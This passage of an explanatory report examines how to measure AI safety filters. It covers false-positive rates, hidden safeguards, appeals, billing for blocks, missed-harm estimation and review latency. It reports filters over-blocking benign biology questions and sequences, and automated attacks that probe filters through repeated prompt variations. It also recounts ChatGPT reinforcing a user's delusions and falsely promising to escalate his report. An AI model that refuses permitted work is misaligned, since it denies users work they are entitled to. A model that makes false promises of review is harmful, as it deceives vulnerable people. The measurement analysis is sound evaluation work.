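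The measured false-positive rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. In June 2026, an outside study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested Fable 5 on harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. The filters blocked 43 of 120 questions, or 36 percent, including all 15 on school biology. This is compatible with Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5 percent of sessions, because school biology made up one in eight test questions and ordinary users ask about it much less often.

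A company can correct for such a mix if it knows the make-up of its own traffic. Suppose a filter blocks every biology question and 1 percent of all other harmless questions. On a test of harmless questions where one in eight is about biology, its false positive rate is about 13 percent. If biology accounts for only 2 percent of harmless live requests, its live rate is about 3 percent. The outsider's result showed that the filter blocked school biology wholesale, but it applied only to the filter as it was when tested. The outsider warned that Anthropic could retune the filter at any time without changing the model, and Anthropic did so in August.

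Test results can also depend on what researchers count as a false positive. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of safety screening for biological design, asked three Claude models to assess benign sequences and toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6 percent of the benign sequences (95 percent interval: 32.7 to 42.6 percent), while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent.

Counting each refusal as a hazard warning made all of those refusals false positives, while excluding them meant that the rate covered only the sequences the model assessed. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused one benign sequence because it contained invalid codes. The researchers didn't count that refusal as a mistaken hazard warning, but a developer who needed the answer might still call it a wrongful block.

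### Appeals, complaints and hidden safeguards

User reports are easy to collect and can reveal errors that no test set anticipates. Anthropic asks people to use the "Send feedback" option if a filter keeps blocking their legitimate work. But these reports come only from people who noticed the block and thought it worth disputing. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 300 requests from security engineers, who report 30 percent of them, and 700 from casual users, who report 1 percent. The company receives 90 reports from engineers and seven from casual users, so engineers file 93 percent of the reports even though they received only 30 percent of the wrongful blocks.

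The share of appeals that succeed is also hard to interpret. It will be higher than the share of all blocks that were wrong if only people with strong cases appeal, and may be lower if attackers routinely appeal to regain access. Anthropic overturned about one ban for every ten appeals, but the share of all its bans that were wrong could be higher or lower than that.

Fallbacks probably reduce complaints further, because the user still gets an answer. A commenter on the blog post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The answer was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the on-screen notice.

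When Anthropic launched Fable 5, one of the model's safeguards took effect without notifying users. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic weakened the answer by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or adjusting a small part of its parameters. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

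Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reported the company's reversal and apology on 10 June, the day after the launch, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. According to a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason.

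While the safeguard was hidden, a lack of complaints was not evidence that it was accurate. A researcher who received a weakened answer could suspect the safeguard but not confirm it, because an ordinary bad answer would have looked the same. The blog post argued that earlier complaints about visible blocks had helped Anthropic make its filters more precise, and that hiding the blocks would remove both this information and much of the incentive to improve.

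The same author also gives a security argument for the other side. Some automated attacks change a prompt repeatedly and watch whether the filter fires. A visible notice gives the attacker a clear signal at every attempt, whereas a slightly worse answer is much harder to detect. Anthropic gave a related reason in a statement that the software developer Willison reproduced. It said that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, while invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly, which allowed the company to release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

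That may have been true, but outsiders had no practical way to check it. The 0.03 percent figure implies a very low false positive rate but, like any trigger rate, does not determine precision. Anthropic could have estimated precision by auditing a sample of the flagged requests, which it could identify but its users could not.

The change also made complaints a poor guide to whether the filter had become worse. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Complaints could therefore have risen because the filter made more mistakes, or because users could now see mistakes it was already making.

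### When reviewers disagree

An audit needs a correct label for each flag, but competent reviewers may disagree on it. Suppose two people each read all 400 flags from the earlier audit and each call 300 of them harmless. They agree that 280 are harmless and 80 are harmful, but split on the remaining 40. The share of wrong flags is 70 percent if both reviewers must call a flag harmless for it to count as wrong, and 80 percent if one is enough. The estimated false positive rate is therefore 0.70 or 0.80 percent, depending on a rule that a company might never publish. That gap is wider than the interval for sampling error.

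The reviewers agree on 90 percent of the flags, but they would agree on many of them by chance. If each reviewer labeled three-quarters of the flags harmless at random, they would agree 62.5 percent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

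The counting rule can have an even larger effect. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared a classifier that sorts refusals by type with four human labellers. The classifier agreed with at least one labeller in 51.57 percent of cases and with the majority in 37 percent. The classifier was weak by current standards, but the gap of more than 14 points between the two figures came entirely from the scoring rule.

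Reviewers may also favour the filter's verdict if they know it flagged every message they are reviewing, and fatigue can make their judgements worse. Mixing in unflagged messages, without marking which are which, reduces the bias towards the filter's verdict. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests for language models, audited a filter that detects refusals. The researchers labelled each flagged answer without knowing which model had written it or which phrase had triggered the filter.

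Companies also use language models as reviewers, which lets them label far more traffic and limits how many private messages their staff read. Anthropic did this to compare how often its filters blocked people who were looking for vulnerabilities to fix. Fable 5.1's filter blocked them slightly less often than Opus 5's had at launch, but Anthropic said the difference was probably noise. A model reviewer can make the same mistakes as the filter, particularly if the company trained both on similar examples, so someone still has to check a sample of its labels by hand.

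### Errors concentrated in one group

A low overall rate can hide a very high rate for a few people. Suppose speakers of one language send 0.1 percent of all acceptable messages, and the filter wrongly flags half of them. These errors account for 0.05 percentage points of an overall false positive rate of 0.75 percent. Among the 300 harmless flags in the audit, about 20 would be in that language. Auditors might reasonably see this as a minor problem, even though those speakers would find the system nearly unusable.

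To detect whether false positive rates differ between groups, a company has to divide the number of wrongly flagged messages in each group by that group's total number of acceptable messages. Software can identify the language of most messages. Profession is harder to identify, because users seldom state it and a company may have good privacy reasons not to infer it. The subject of a request is a rough substitute for profession.

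False positive rates varied widely by subject in Sharma and colleagues' tests. Their filters wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions from MMLU, but 26.05 percent of those from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions written by experts. A professional chemist would therefore have had far more questions wrongly flagged than the 0.38-point rise in overall refusals suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they set their probe and their larger classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

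*Refusal Is Not Scored* audited a much smaller sample of 67 flagged answers and found that 63 really were refusals, a precision of 94 percent (95 percent interval, 85 to 98). All four errors came from prompts about North Korea, in long answers that happened to contain a phrase typical of refusals. The filter was right in all 54 cases where such a phrase opened the answer, but wrong in four of the 13 where it came later. Two of the three models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, had one flagged answer each, and both flags were wrong. The 94 percent therefore reflects the filter's performance on the third model, Llama 3.1, and would be misleading if applied to the other two.

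Concentration also affects how to interpret the 0.03 percent estimate for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have altered about 30 percent of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, it would have altered about 3 percent. Both rates are far higher than the overall estimate, so the people most likely to be affected had much more reason to worry than the average user.

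### Charging for blocked requests

False positive figures now affect what Anthropic's customers pay. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a filter blocked before the model produced any output. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that this applied to all of the company's production models, and described Fable 5's safeguards as "deliberately conservative".

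By September, Anthropic had begun charging for such blocks in three categories: biology, frontier language-model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Early blocks for cybersecurity and general harms remained free. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. An attacker who sends thousands of variations of a prompt to find one that works must now pay for the failed attempts.

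Anthropic chose the three categories because they had few false positives, but its two explanations use different measures. The developer guide refers to "low volumes of false positives", while the company's help page says these categories have its lowest false positive rates. The volume can be low because few people ask about a subject, and even the lowest rate can be high. Anthropic gave no numbers for either measure.

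A customer who receives a bill has more reason to care about precision, because even with a very low false positive rate, most charges can go to people who did nothing harmful.

Anthropic's definition of "false positive" could also affect who pays, because the company says it may change the billed categories as it refines its measurements. If it counts errors by its written policy, a toxicologist's legitimate request that it deliberately blocks does not count as a false positive, but the toxicologist still pays for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus 5. The same could happen to a developer who asks for a "reasoning" field in the model's output, which the guide lists as a common trigger for the filter against extracting the model's reasoning.

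## How can harm that the filters missed be estimated?

An audit of flagged messages can show which flags were wrong, but not which violations the filter missed. A company could review every flag it ever raised and still not know whether the filter misses one violation in ten or nine in ten.

If a company has no filter for a kind of harm, its log contains no flags for that harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

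Recall on a test set is an average over the kinds of violation in the set, so it can be a poor substitute for live recall when the mix in live use is different. Suppose a filter catches 98 percent of blunt requests and 50 percent of disguised ones. If four-fifths of the violations in the test are blunt, recall is about 88 percent. If only a fifth are blunt in live use, because people have learned what gets blocked, recall falls to about 60 percent.

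A filter's recall also depends on the kind of rule it checks. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested two safety classifiers on a rule that neither had learned in training: an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, recall was about twelve percentage points lower for this rule than for the rules covered in training. To estimate its filter's recall on live traffic, a company has to find violations in the traffic that the filter passed.

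### What an empty sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages and find no violations. If a share *p* of all unflagged messages contain violations, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so the result is reasonable evidence against any higher rate. In general, after *n* messages with no violations, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

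With a limit of 0.1 percent, there could still be as many as 100,000 violations in 100 million unflagged messages. To lower that maximum to 1,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 messages and find no violations.

The limit on recall is just as loose. Out of a million messages, the hypothetical filter from the first section correctly flagged 900 and passed 995,000, including 100 violations. A random sample of 3,000 passed messages would have about a three in four chance of containing none of those 100. If it contained none, the reviewers could conclude only that the filter had missed at most 995 violations, which puts its recall between 47 and 100 percent.

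The rule also depends on reviewers recognising every violation they read. If they recognise only 60 percent, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, and the clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.17 percent.

### Sampling where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by using the filter's scores. Messages that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be violations than messages with very low scores, so reviewers read more of them and then weight each finding by the number of messages it represents. Here is how that might work for the 995,000 messages that the filter passed:

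| | Just below the threshold | All other passed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 20,000 | 975,000 |
| Misses among them (unknown to the reviewers) | 80 | 20 |
| Messages read | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Messages that each one read represents | 10 | 975 |
| Misses the reviewers can expect to find | 8 | 0.02 |

When weighted, the eight misses found near the threshold represent about 80 misses, with a standard error of about 28. Weighting is essential because the raw count of eight violations in 3,000 messages would give a miss rate of 0.27 percent, more than 25 times the true rate.

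The weakness is in the right-hand column, where finding no violations in a sample of 1,000 is still consistent with a rate as high as 0.3 percent. That would mean more than 2,900 misses among the other messages. If the reviewers found one violation in that sample, their estimate of total misses would rise from about 80 to more than 1,000. Sampling heavily near the threshold therefore gives a good estimate of narrow misses but a poor one of violations that the filter confidently passed. This matters because a well-disguised violation can get a very low score. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, missed violations tended to be judged "safe" with high confidence, and the scores gave little help in finding them.

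*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sampling system that the social media company Pinterest has used every day for over a year. The system draws each post with a probability based on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection. Across three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times the share in samples based on views alone.

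The team also tested how the method can go wrong. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on risky posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the ordinary score. When the researchers made the score worse at separating good posts from bad ones, the interval widened by up to 63 percent, but the estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value. As long as the sampler records each item's probability of selection, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

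### Correcting a raw rate for known errors

A company can also use a classifier to count violations and then correct the count for the classifier's known error rates. Epidemiologists do this for imperfect medical tests, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It is the trigger-rate formula solved for prevalence, as in the earlier example of a service with little misuse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to labels made by language models and estimates both error rates from a *calibration set* that people have also labelled.

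This table shows how far the estimate moves with the assumed false positive rate, for a trigger rate of 1.089 percent and a recall of 90 percent:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | −0.01% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 0.8% | 0.32% |

Lowering the assumed false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point doubles the estimated prevalence, and raising it by the same amount makes the estimate negative. An error in recall matters much less here. If recall is 80 percent instead of 90, the estimate rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. Measuring a false positive rate of 1 percent to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 messages labelled as acceptable, and even then the estimated prevalence could range from zero to 0.21 percent.

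Auditing a random sample of flags avoids the subtraction. If 33 of 400 sampled flags are correct, precision is about 8.3 percent, and correct flags make up 0.09 percent of traffic. Dividing that share by a recall of 90 percent gives a prevalence of 0.10 percent, with an interval of about 0.07 to 0.13 percent.

Both calculations assume a value for recall, though, which is what the company wanted to find out. If the filter's live recall is 45 percent instead of 90, the same number of correct flags implies 2,000 violations per million messages, and the filter missed 1,100 of them instead of 100. So a company can't find out how much its filter misses by correcting the filter's own trigger rate. The correction is more useful for a second classifier that labels a random sample of all traffic, provided that people have measured the classifier's errors on the same traffic.

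That proviso is easy to neglect because calibration sets are expensive, which makes reusing one tempting. Fiedler (2026) studied the effect of applying one set of error rates to two different models' answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The formula's denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one AI judge scored 0.38 on this measure for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using shared error rates on these answers produced a confident finding in favour of the worse model. A company takes a similar risk if it calibrates a classifier on one model's conversations and keeps the error rates when it releases the next model.

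Corrected figures can differ widely depending on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. It labelled 4.90 percent of them as related to mental health under a broad definition (95 percent interval, 4.84 to 4.95), but 0.21 percent under a narrow one, which required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem.

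The interval around 4.90 percent covers only sampling error. In a check against human labels on 370 conversations, the classifier had a recall of 87 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. If those rates held for the whole dataset, false positives alone would account for every flag, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an estimate slightly below zero. Precision in the same check was 67 percent, and correcting with precision and recall instead gives about 3.8 percent. Both corrections are reasonable, and they most likely disagree because the small sample differed from the full dataset, since the sample's published rates imply that about a tenth of it concerned mental health.

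### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

In *prediction-powered inference*, an AI labels a large random sample, and both the AI and human reviewers label a smaller one. The company estimates the AI's bias by subtracting the human rate from the AI's rate on the smaller sample, then subtracts that estimate from the AI's rate on the large sample. This method doesn't require separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate.

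Suppose an AI labels a million messages and flags 0.12 percent of them as violating. It also labels 10,000 messages that human reviewers read. It flags 12 of these, and the reviewers confirm nine and find one violation that it missed, for a total of ten. The AI's estimate is therefore too high by 0.02 percentage points, and the corrected prevalence is 0.10 percent. The reviewers' labels alone would give the same estimate, but with a standard error of 0.032 percentage points instead of 0.020. Without the AI, reviewers would have to read two and a half times as many messages to get the same precision.

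A less precise AI can make the estimate worse than using human labels alone. If it flags 30 of the 10,000 messages and the reviewers again confirm nine, the standard error rises to 0.047 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a tuned version of the method that gives the AI's labels less weight when they are less informative. For yes-or-no labels, they show that this version is as precise in large samples as the data allow, so it should do at least as well as Rogan–Gladen. In this example, tuning would reduce the standard error to about 0.027 points, a small improvement on human labels alone. The tuned version also performed well in Fiedler's simulations, where each model had its own calibration data.

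All of these methods intrude on users' privacy, because they require people to read some messages that no filter flagged, and nearly all of those messages come from users who did nothing wrong. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. A safety audit exposes users in the same way, although its purpose is different.

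### Comparing two detection channels

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many violations the filters missed. Suppose a filter correctly flags 900 violations, and a second detector, running on the same messages, finds 200. The filter also flagged 180 of those 200, or 90 percent. If the two work independently, the filter caught about 90 percent of all violations, so there were about 1,000 in total and about 80 escaped both.

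The second detector can be weak. In this example it finds only a fifth of the violations. But it must be independent of the first, and detectors seldom are, because obvious violations are easy for both to catch. If there were really 2,000 violations, half of them in a language that neither detector handles, the counts would still be 900, 200 and 180, and the estimate would still be 1,000.

Dependence can also reduce the overlap between detectors. If the second channel is user reports and the filter blocks harmful answers, users never see the answers the filter caught and can't report them. The overlap would be close to zero, and so would the estimated share of harm that the filter catches. For a fair comparison, both detectors must examine the traffic before anything is blocked.

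### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

The best-known prevalence figures for a chatbot come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025 while the Raine family was suing it over a teenager's suicide. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and estimated how often such conversations occurred in live use.

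| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and estimated that 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the counts can't be added. For suicide, the user and message figures also use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

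OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved. It explained that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, just as a good test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it gave no sample size, confidence intervals or error rates, and did not say whether it had corrected the figures for false positives.

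That omission makes a large difference. Suppose 0.15 percent is the raw share of users that the system flagged. If the false positive rate were 0.1 percent and recall were 80 percent, the true share would be about 0.06 percent. If those rates were 0.01 percent and 50 percent, it would be about 0.28 percent. Out of 800 million users, these shares equal roughly 500,000 and 2.2 million people. The published figure is good evidence that many people in distress use ChatGPT, but it is not a precise count.

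The 0.15 percent includes people who mentioned suicide and received a helpful answer, so it does not count failures. Estimating harm would also require the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reported that its latest update had reduced such responses by an estimated 65 percent for suicide and self-harm, but did not give the rate before or after. On a test of difficult conversations, compliance with its guidelines rose from 77 to 91 percent, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the scores do not give the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even a published failure rate would have depended on who rated the responses.

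OpenAI's later posts update the number of users but not the prevalence. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, and *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reported more than one billion. Applying the old prevalence of 0.15 percent to a billion users gives 1.5 million people, but this estimate assumes that neither the users nor their conversations have changed.

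Outside tests can provide some of the missing information about how models respond. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic, but simulations can't show how many real users are in crisis.

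### Prevalence on social media platforms

Social media companies have more experience with this kind of measurement, but they usually count views. Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of all views on a given day that went to violating content, and Meta and YouTube have also published view-based rates. A violating post therefore counts once for each view it receives. Most chatbot answers have a single reader, so the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's share of messages.

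Dobi and colleagues also describe *user reach*, the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violating item. OpenAI's weekly figures are also shares of users, and such shares depend on the length of the period. If 0.15 percent of a stable group of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could range from 0.15 percent, if the same people show them every week, to 7.8 percent, if different people show them each week.

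Pinterest tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, which can easily outnumber real violations when harm is rare. It sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. It normally applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when false positives reach about a tenth of the measured rate or the labeller's bias grows large enough to look like a real trend. It treats any sudden rise as suspect until someone has rechecked the labels.

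With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of about 5 to 6.5 percent in the prevalence of harmful content in a policy area. It keeps the absolute levels confidential, so outsiders can assess the method but not how much harmful content users see.

### Detecting drift without new labels

An estimate of recall that was accurate in January can be wrong by June, because users, attackers and models change. Rao and colleagues list detecting this *drift* among the unsolved problems of monitoring. Weekly human audits would reveal it, but slowly and at great expense. The alternative is to watch unlabelled traffic for signs of change and audit only when they appear.

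Missed harm doesn't show up in the trigger rate, so Sandoval and Topcu use the classifier's internal state. They train two probes on it, using examples labelled under the company's policy. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. In live use, a statistical test adds up the evidence that doubtful verdicts have become more common than in normal traffic and raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. An increase in doubtful "safe" verdicts suggests missed harm, while an increase in doubtful "unsafe" verdicts suggests wrongful blocks.

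The researchers tested this on Llama-Guard-3, a widely available safety classifier, by adding examples from one new category of harm at a time to recorded traffic. The first 2,000 items were normal, and the new category's share then rose steadily from zero to 30 percent over the next 19,000. They tested each of ten categories ten times, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. At the median alarm, the new category made up 11.5 percent of incoming items.

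On this schedule, about 420 items from the new category would have arrived by the time the share reached 11.5 percent, which is a lot of attack traffic. A campaign that makes up one message in 10,000 on a large service could still do serious harm, but its share would be far below any the experiment tested. The monitor also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on normal traffic. A simpler monitor that compared the distribution of the classifier's scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4 percent, and raised no false alarms. The simpler monitor may be the better choice for a company that only wants a warning.

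Engineers can also use the probes to repair the system after an alarm. Reviewers label a few hundred recent items, and the engineers retrain the probes to correct the classifier's verdicts. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, this restored the earlier standard within the labelling budget, using a median of 600 labels.

When the researchers ran several campaigns in succession and updated the monitor's baseline for normal traffic after each repair, two later campaigns, involving fraud and material harm, set off no alarm. Audits took place only after an alarm, so there were no labels to show whether those campaigns had done damage. A company that relies on such a monitor therefore still needs occasional random audits. The experiments also used simulated drift, in English and in single exchanges. The probes need access to the classifier's internal state, which a company that rents its filter from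 a vendor may not have.

### User reports and incident databases

People outside the monitoring system sometimes report harm that it missed. A confirmed report proves that at least one violation got through, even if a sample of outputs contained none. But the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of misses. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports at Pinterest, and they point out that some people don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. This problem is probably worse for chatbots, because users who receive dangerous instructions often asked for them. Users in a delusional state may also see nothing to report.

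Journalists and families can uncover other cases. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of one such failure. A company's count of alerts leaves out those that should have been sent but weren't, so someone has to find these failures another way.

Incident databases collect cases like these across companies, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unrecorded or how many conversations took place in total. An increase in entries may reflect more harm, more users or more press attention. Rao and colleagues also found that organisations share too little information about incidents, which leaves these databases incomplete.

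Incidents are more useful as starting points for a search. A company can run the reported conversation through its current filter to see whether the filter still misses it, then look for similar conversations in its unflagged traffic. If the search finds fifty more, the company has found a gap that a random sample of 3,000 messages would almost certainly have missed.

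## What does the speed of human review show?

After a filter or user report flags a case, a person may still have to decide what to do about it, and harm can continue during the wait. Review latency measures the length of that wait, but companies use different start and end points.

### The stages of a delay

Suppose a user describes plans for an attack in a chat at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the company scans such chats once a night. The times in this example are invented.

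| Stage | What happens | Time taken | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to flag | The scan flags the chat at 2 a.m. on Tuesday | 17 hours | Infrequent scans, or signs that emerge only over many messages |
| Flag to first look | A reviewer opens the case at 2:40 a.m. | 40 minutes | Backlogs, thin staffing at night |
| First look to decision | A senior colleague decides on a ban at 3:10 a.m. | 30 minutes | Escalation, translation, disagreement |
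| Decision to action | The account closes at 3:15 a.m. | 5 minutes | Separate tools for review and enforcement |
| Action to notice | The user receives an email at 9:15 a.m. | 6 hours | Messages sent in batches, or not at all |

The company could truthfully report a latency of 40 minutes (flag to first look), 70 minutes (flag to decision) or more than 18 hours (event to action). If it scanned hourly instead of nightly, the last figure would fall by most of a day and the other two would not change.

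The time from event to flag is the hardest to measure, because a company learns about an event only if something flags it. While OpenAI was not searching chats for signs of distress, it had no review latency to measure for those chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, suggests that this stage can still fail. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parental alert arrived. They received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute concluded that alerts probably depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. An outside test can't rule out that reviewers saw the new accounts' messages and decided against an alert. But if the Institute is right,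 a teenager in crisis on a new account could wait weeks for a flag, and a latency figure that starts at the flag would leave out that wait.

Users can also believe that a review has begun when it hasn't. In May 2025, ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a user named Allan Brooks for nearly a month. When he asked to report this to OpenAI, the chatbot told him it would escalate the conversation for internal review. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, lists this among several false promises. He also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He did this analysis after the fact, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was running those tools on live chats at the time.

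### Medians and unfinished cases

Suppose reviewers take ten minutes each to decide 900 of 1,000 cases, five hours each for another 90 and five days each for the last ten. The median is ten minutes, and would be the same if the slowest ten cases took a year each. The mean is 108 minutes. Even the 99th percentile, the time within which reviewers finish 99 percent of cases, is only five hours. The slowest ten may matter most, since a serious case often needs escalation and a case in a rare language may wait for someone who can read it.

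Some published medians are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company calculates the median time to act for each category of content by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Imagine a category with three subcategories, in which ten reports have a median of one hour, twenty have a median of two hours, and 5,000 have a median of 72 hours. The published figure would be two hours, although a typical report waits about three days. OpenAI also prints "0 Hours" for any median between one and 30 minutes, which hides differences that matter far more to someone in danger than in a dispute over spam.

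The median response time can fall even if the slowest cases don't get faster. TikTok (2025) reported that it had cut its median response time to trusted flaggers by 20 hours. Trusted flaggers are organisations with special status under EU law for reporting illegal content, and TikTok received 82 reports from them in the period. The median of 82 response times depends only on the middle two, so 40 of the responses could have become slower.

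Latency figures based only on closed cases leave out the ones that have waited longest. A small test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, shows how large the effect can be. CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held two conversations with ChatGPT about suicide and eating disorders, and on 17 September 2025 reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, one reply arrived after seven days and the other 19 reports were unanswered after two weeks. The average response time for answered reports was therefore seven days, but the median for all 20 was more than fourteen.

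CCDH measured replies, and OpenAI may have reviewed some reports without replying. On its page about the UK's Online Safety Act, OpenAI says it aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days and follows up only when it needs or has more information. But a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether the report was reviewed or lost.

Leaving out open cases also rewards the wrong behaviour. If reviewers always take the newest case, the average for closed cases stays low while old ones pile up. If they then spend a month clearing the backlog, the average rises even though the service is improving. A company can avoid this by grouping cases by the day they were flagged and reporting the share that reviewers decided within an hour, a day and a week, with undecided cases kept in the denominator. The age of the oldest open case is also worth publishing, because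 a median can hide cases that have been neglected.

### How a queue grows

Under *Little's law*, the average number of cases in a stable queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case spends there. If 1,200 flags arrive each day and wait an average of two days, about 2,400 cases are waiting at any moment. The law holds whatever order reviewers work in, so it can be used to check a company's figures. If this company reported only 500 open cases, the average wait should be about ten hours rather than two days, so one of its three figures would be wrong or cover different cases.

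Little's law doesn't explain why waits become long. For that, the simplest model is the M/M/1 queue, in which cases arrive at random, review times vary at random, and a single server handles one case at a time. If λ cases arrive per hour and the server can clear μ per hour, the average time in the system, including the review itself, is 1 / (μ − λ) hours. For a server that can clear 100 cases an hour:

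| Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 |

Going from 90 to 99 arrivals an hour increases the work by a tenth but makes the average case take ten times as long. Cases often arrive in random bunches, and the server can clear them only with its spare capacity, which has shrunk from ten cases an hour to one. The average again understates the worst waits, since one case in twenty takes more than three hours at 99 arrivals an hour.

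A real team has many reviewers, but the pattern is similar. Twenty people who each take twelve minutes per case have the same total capacity of 100 cases an hour. The average time from arrival to decision rises from about 15 minutes at 90 arrivals an hour to about 69 minutes at 99.

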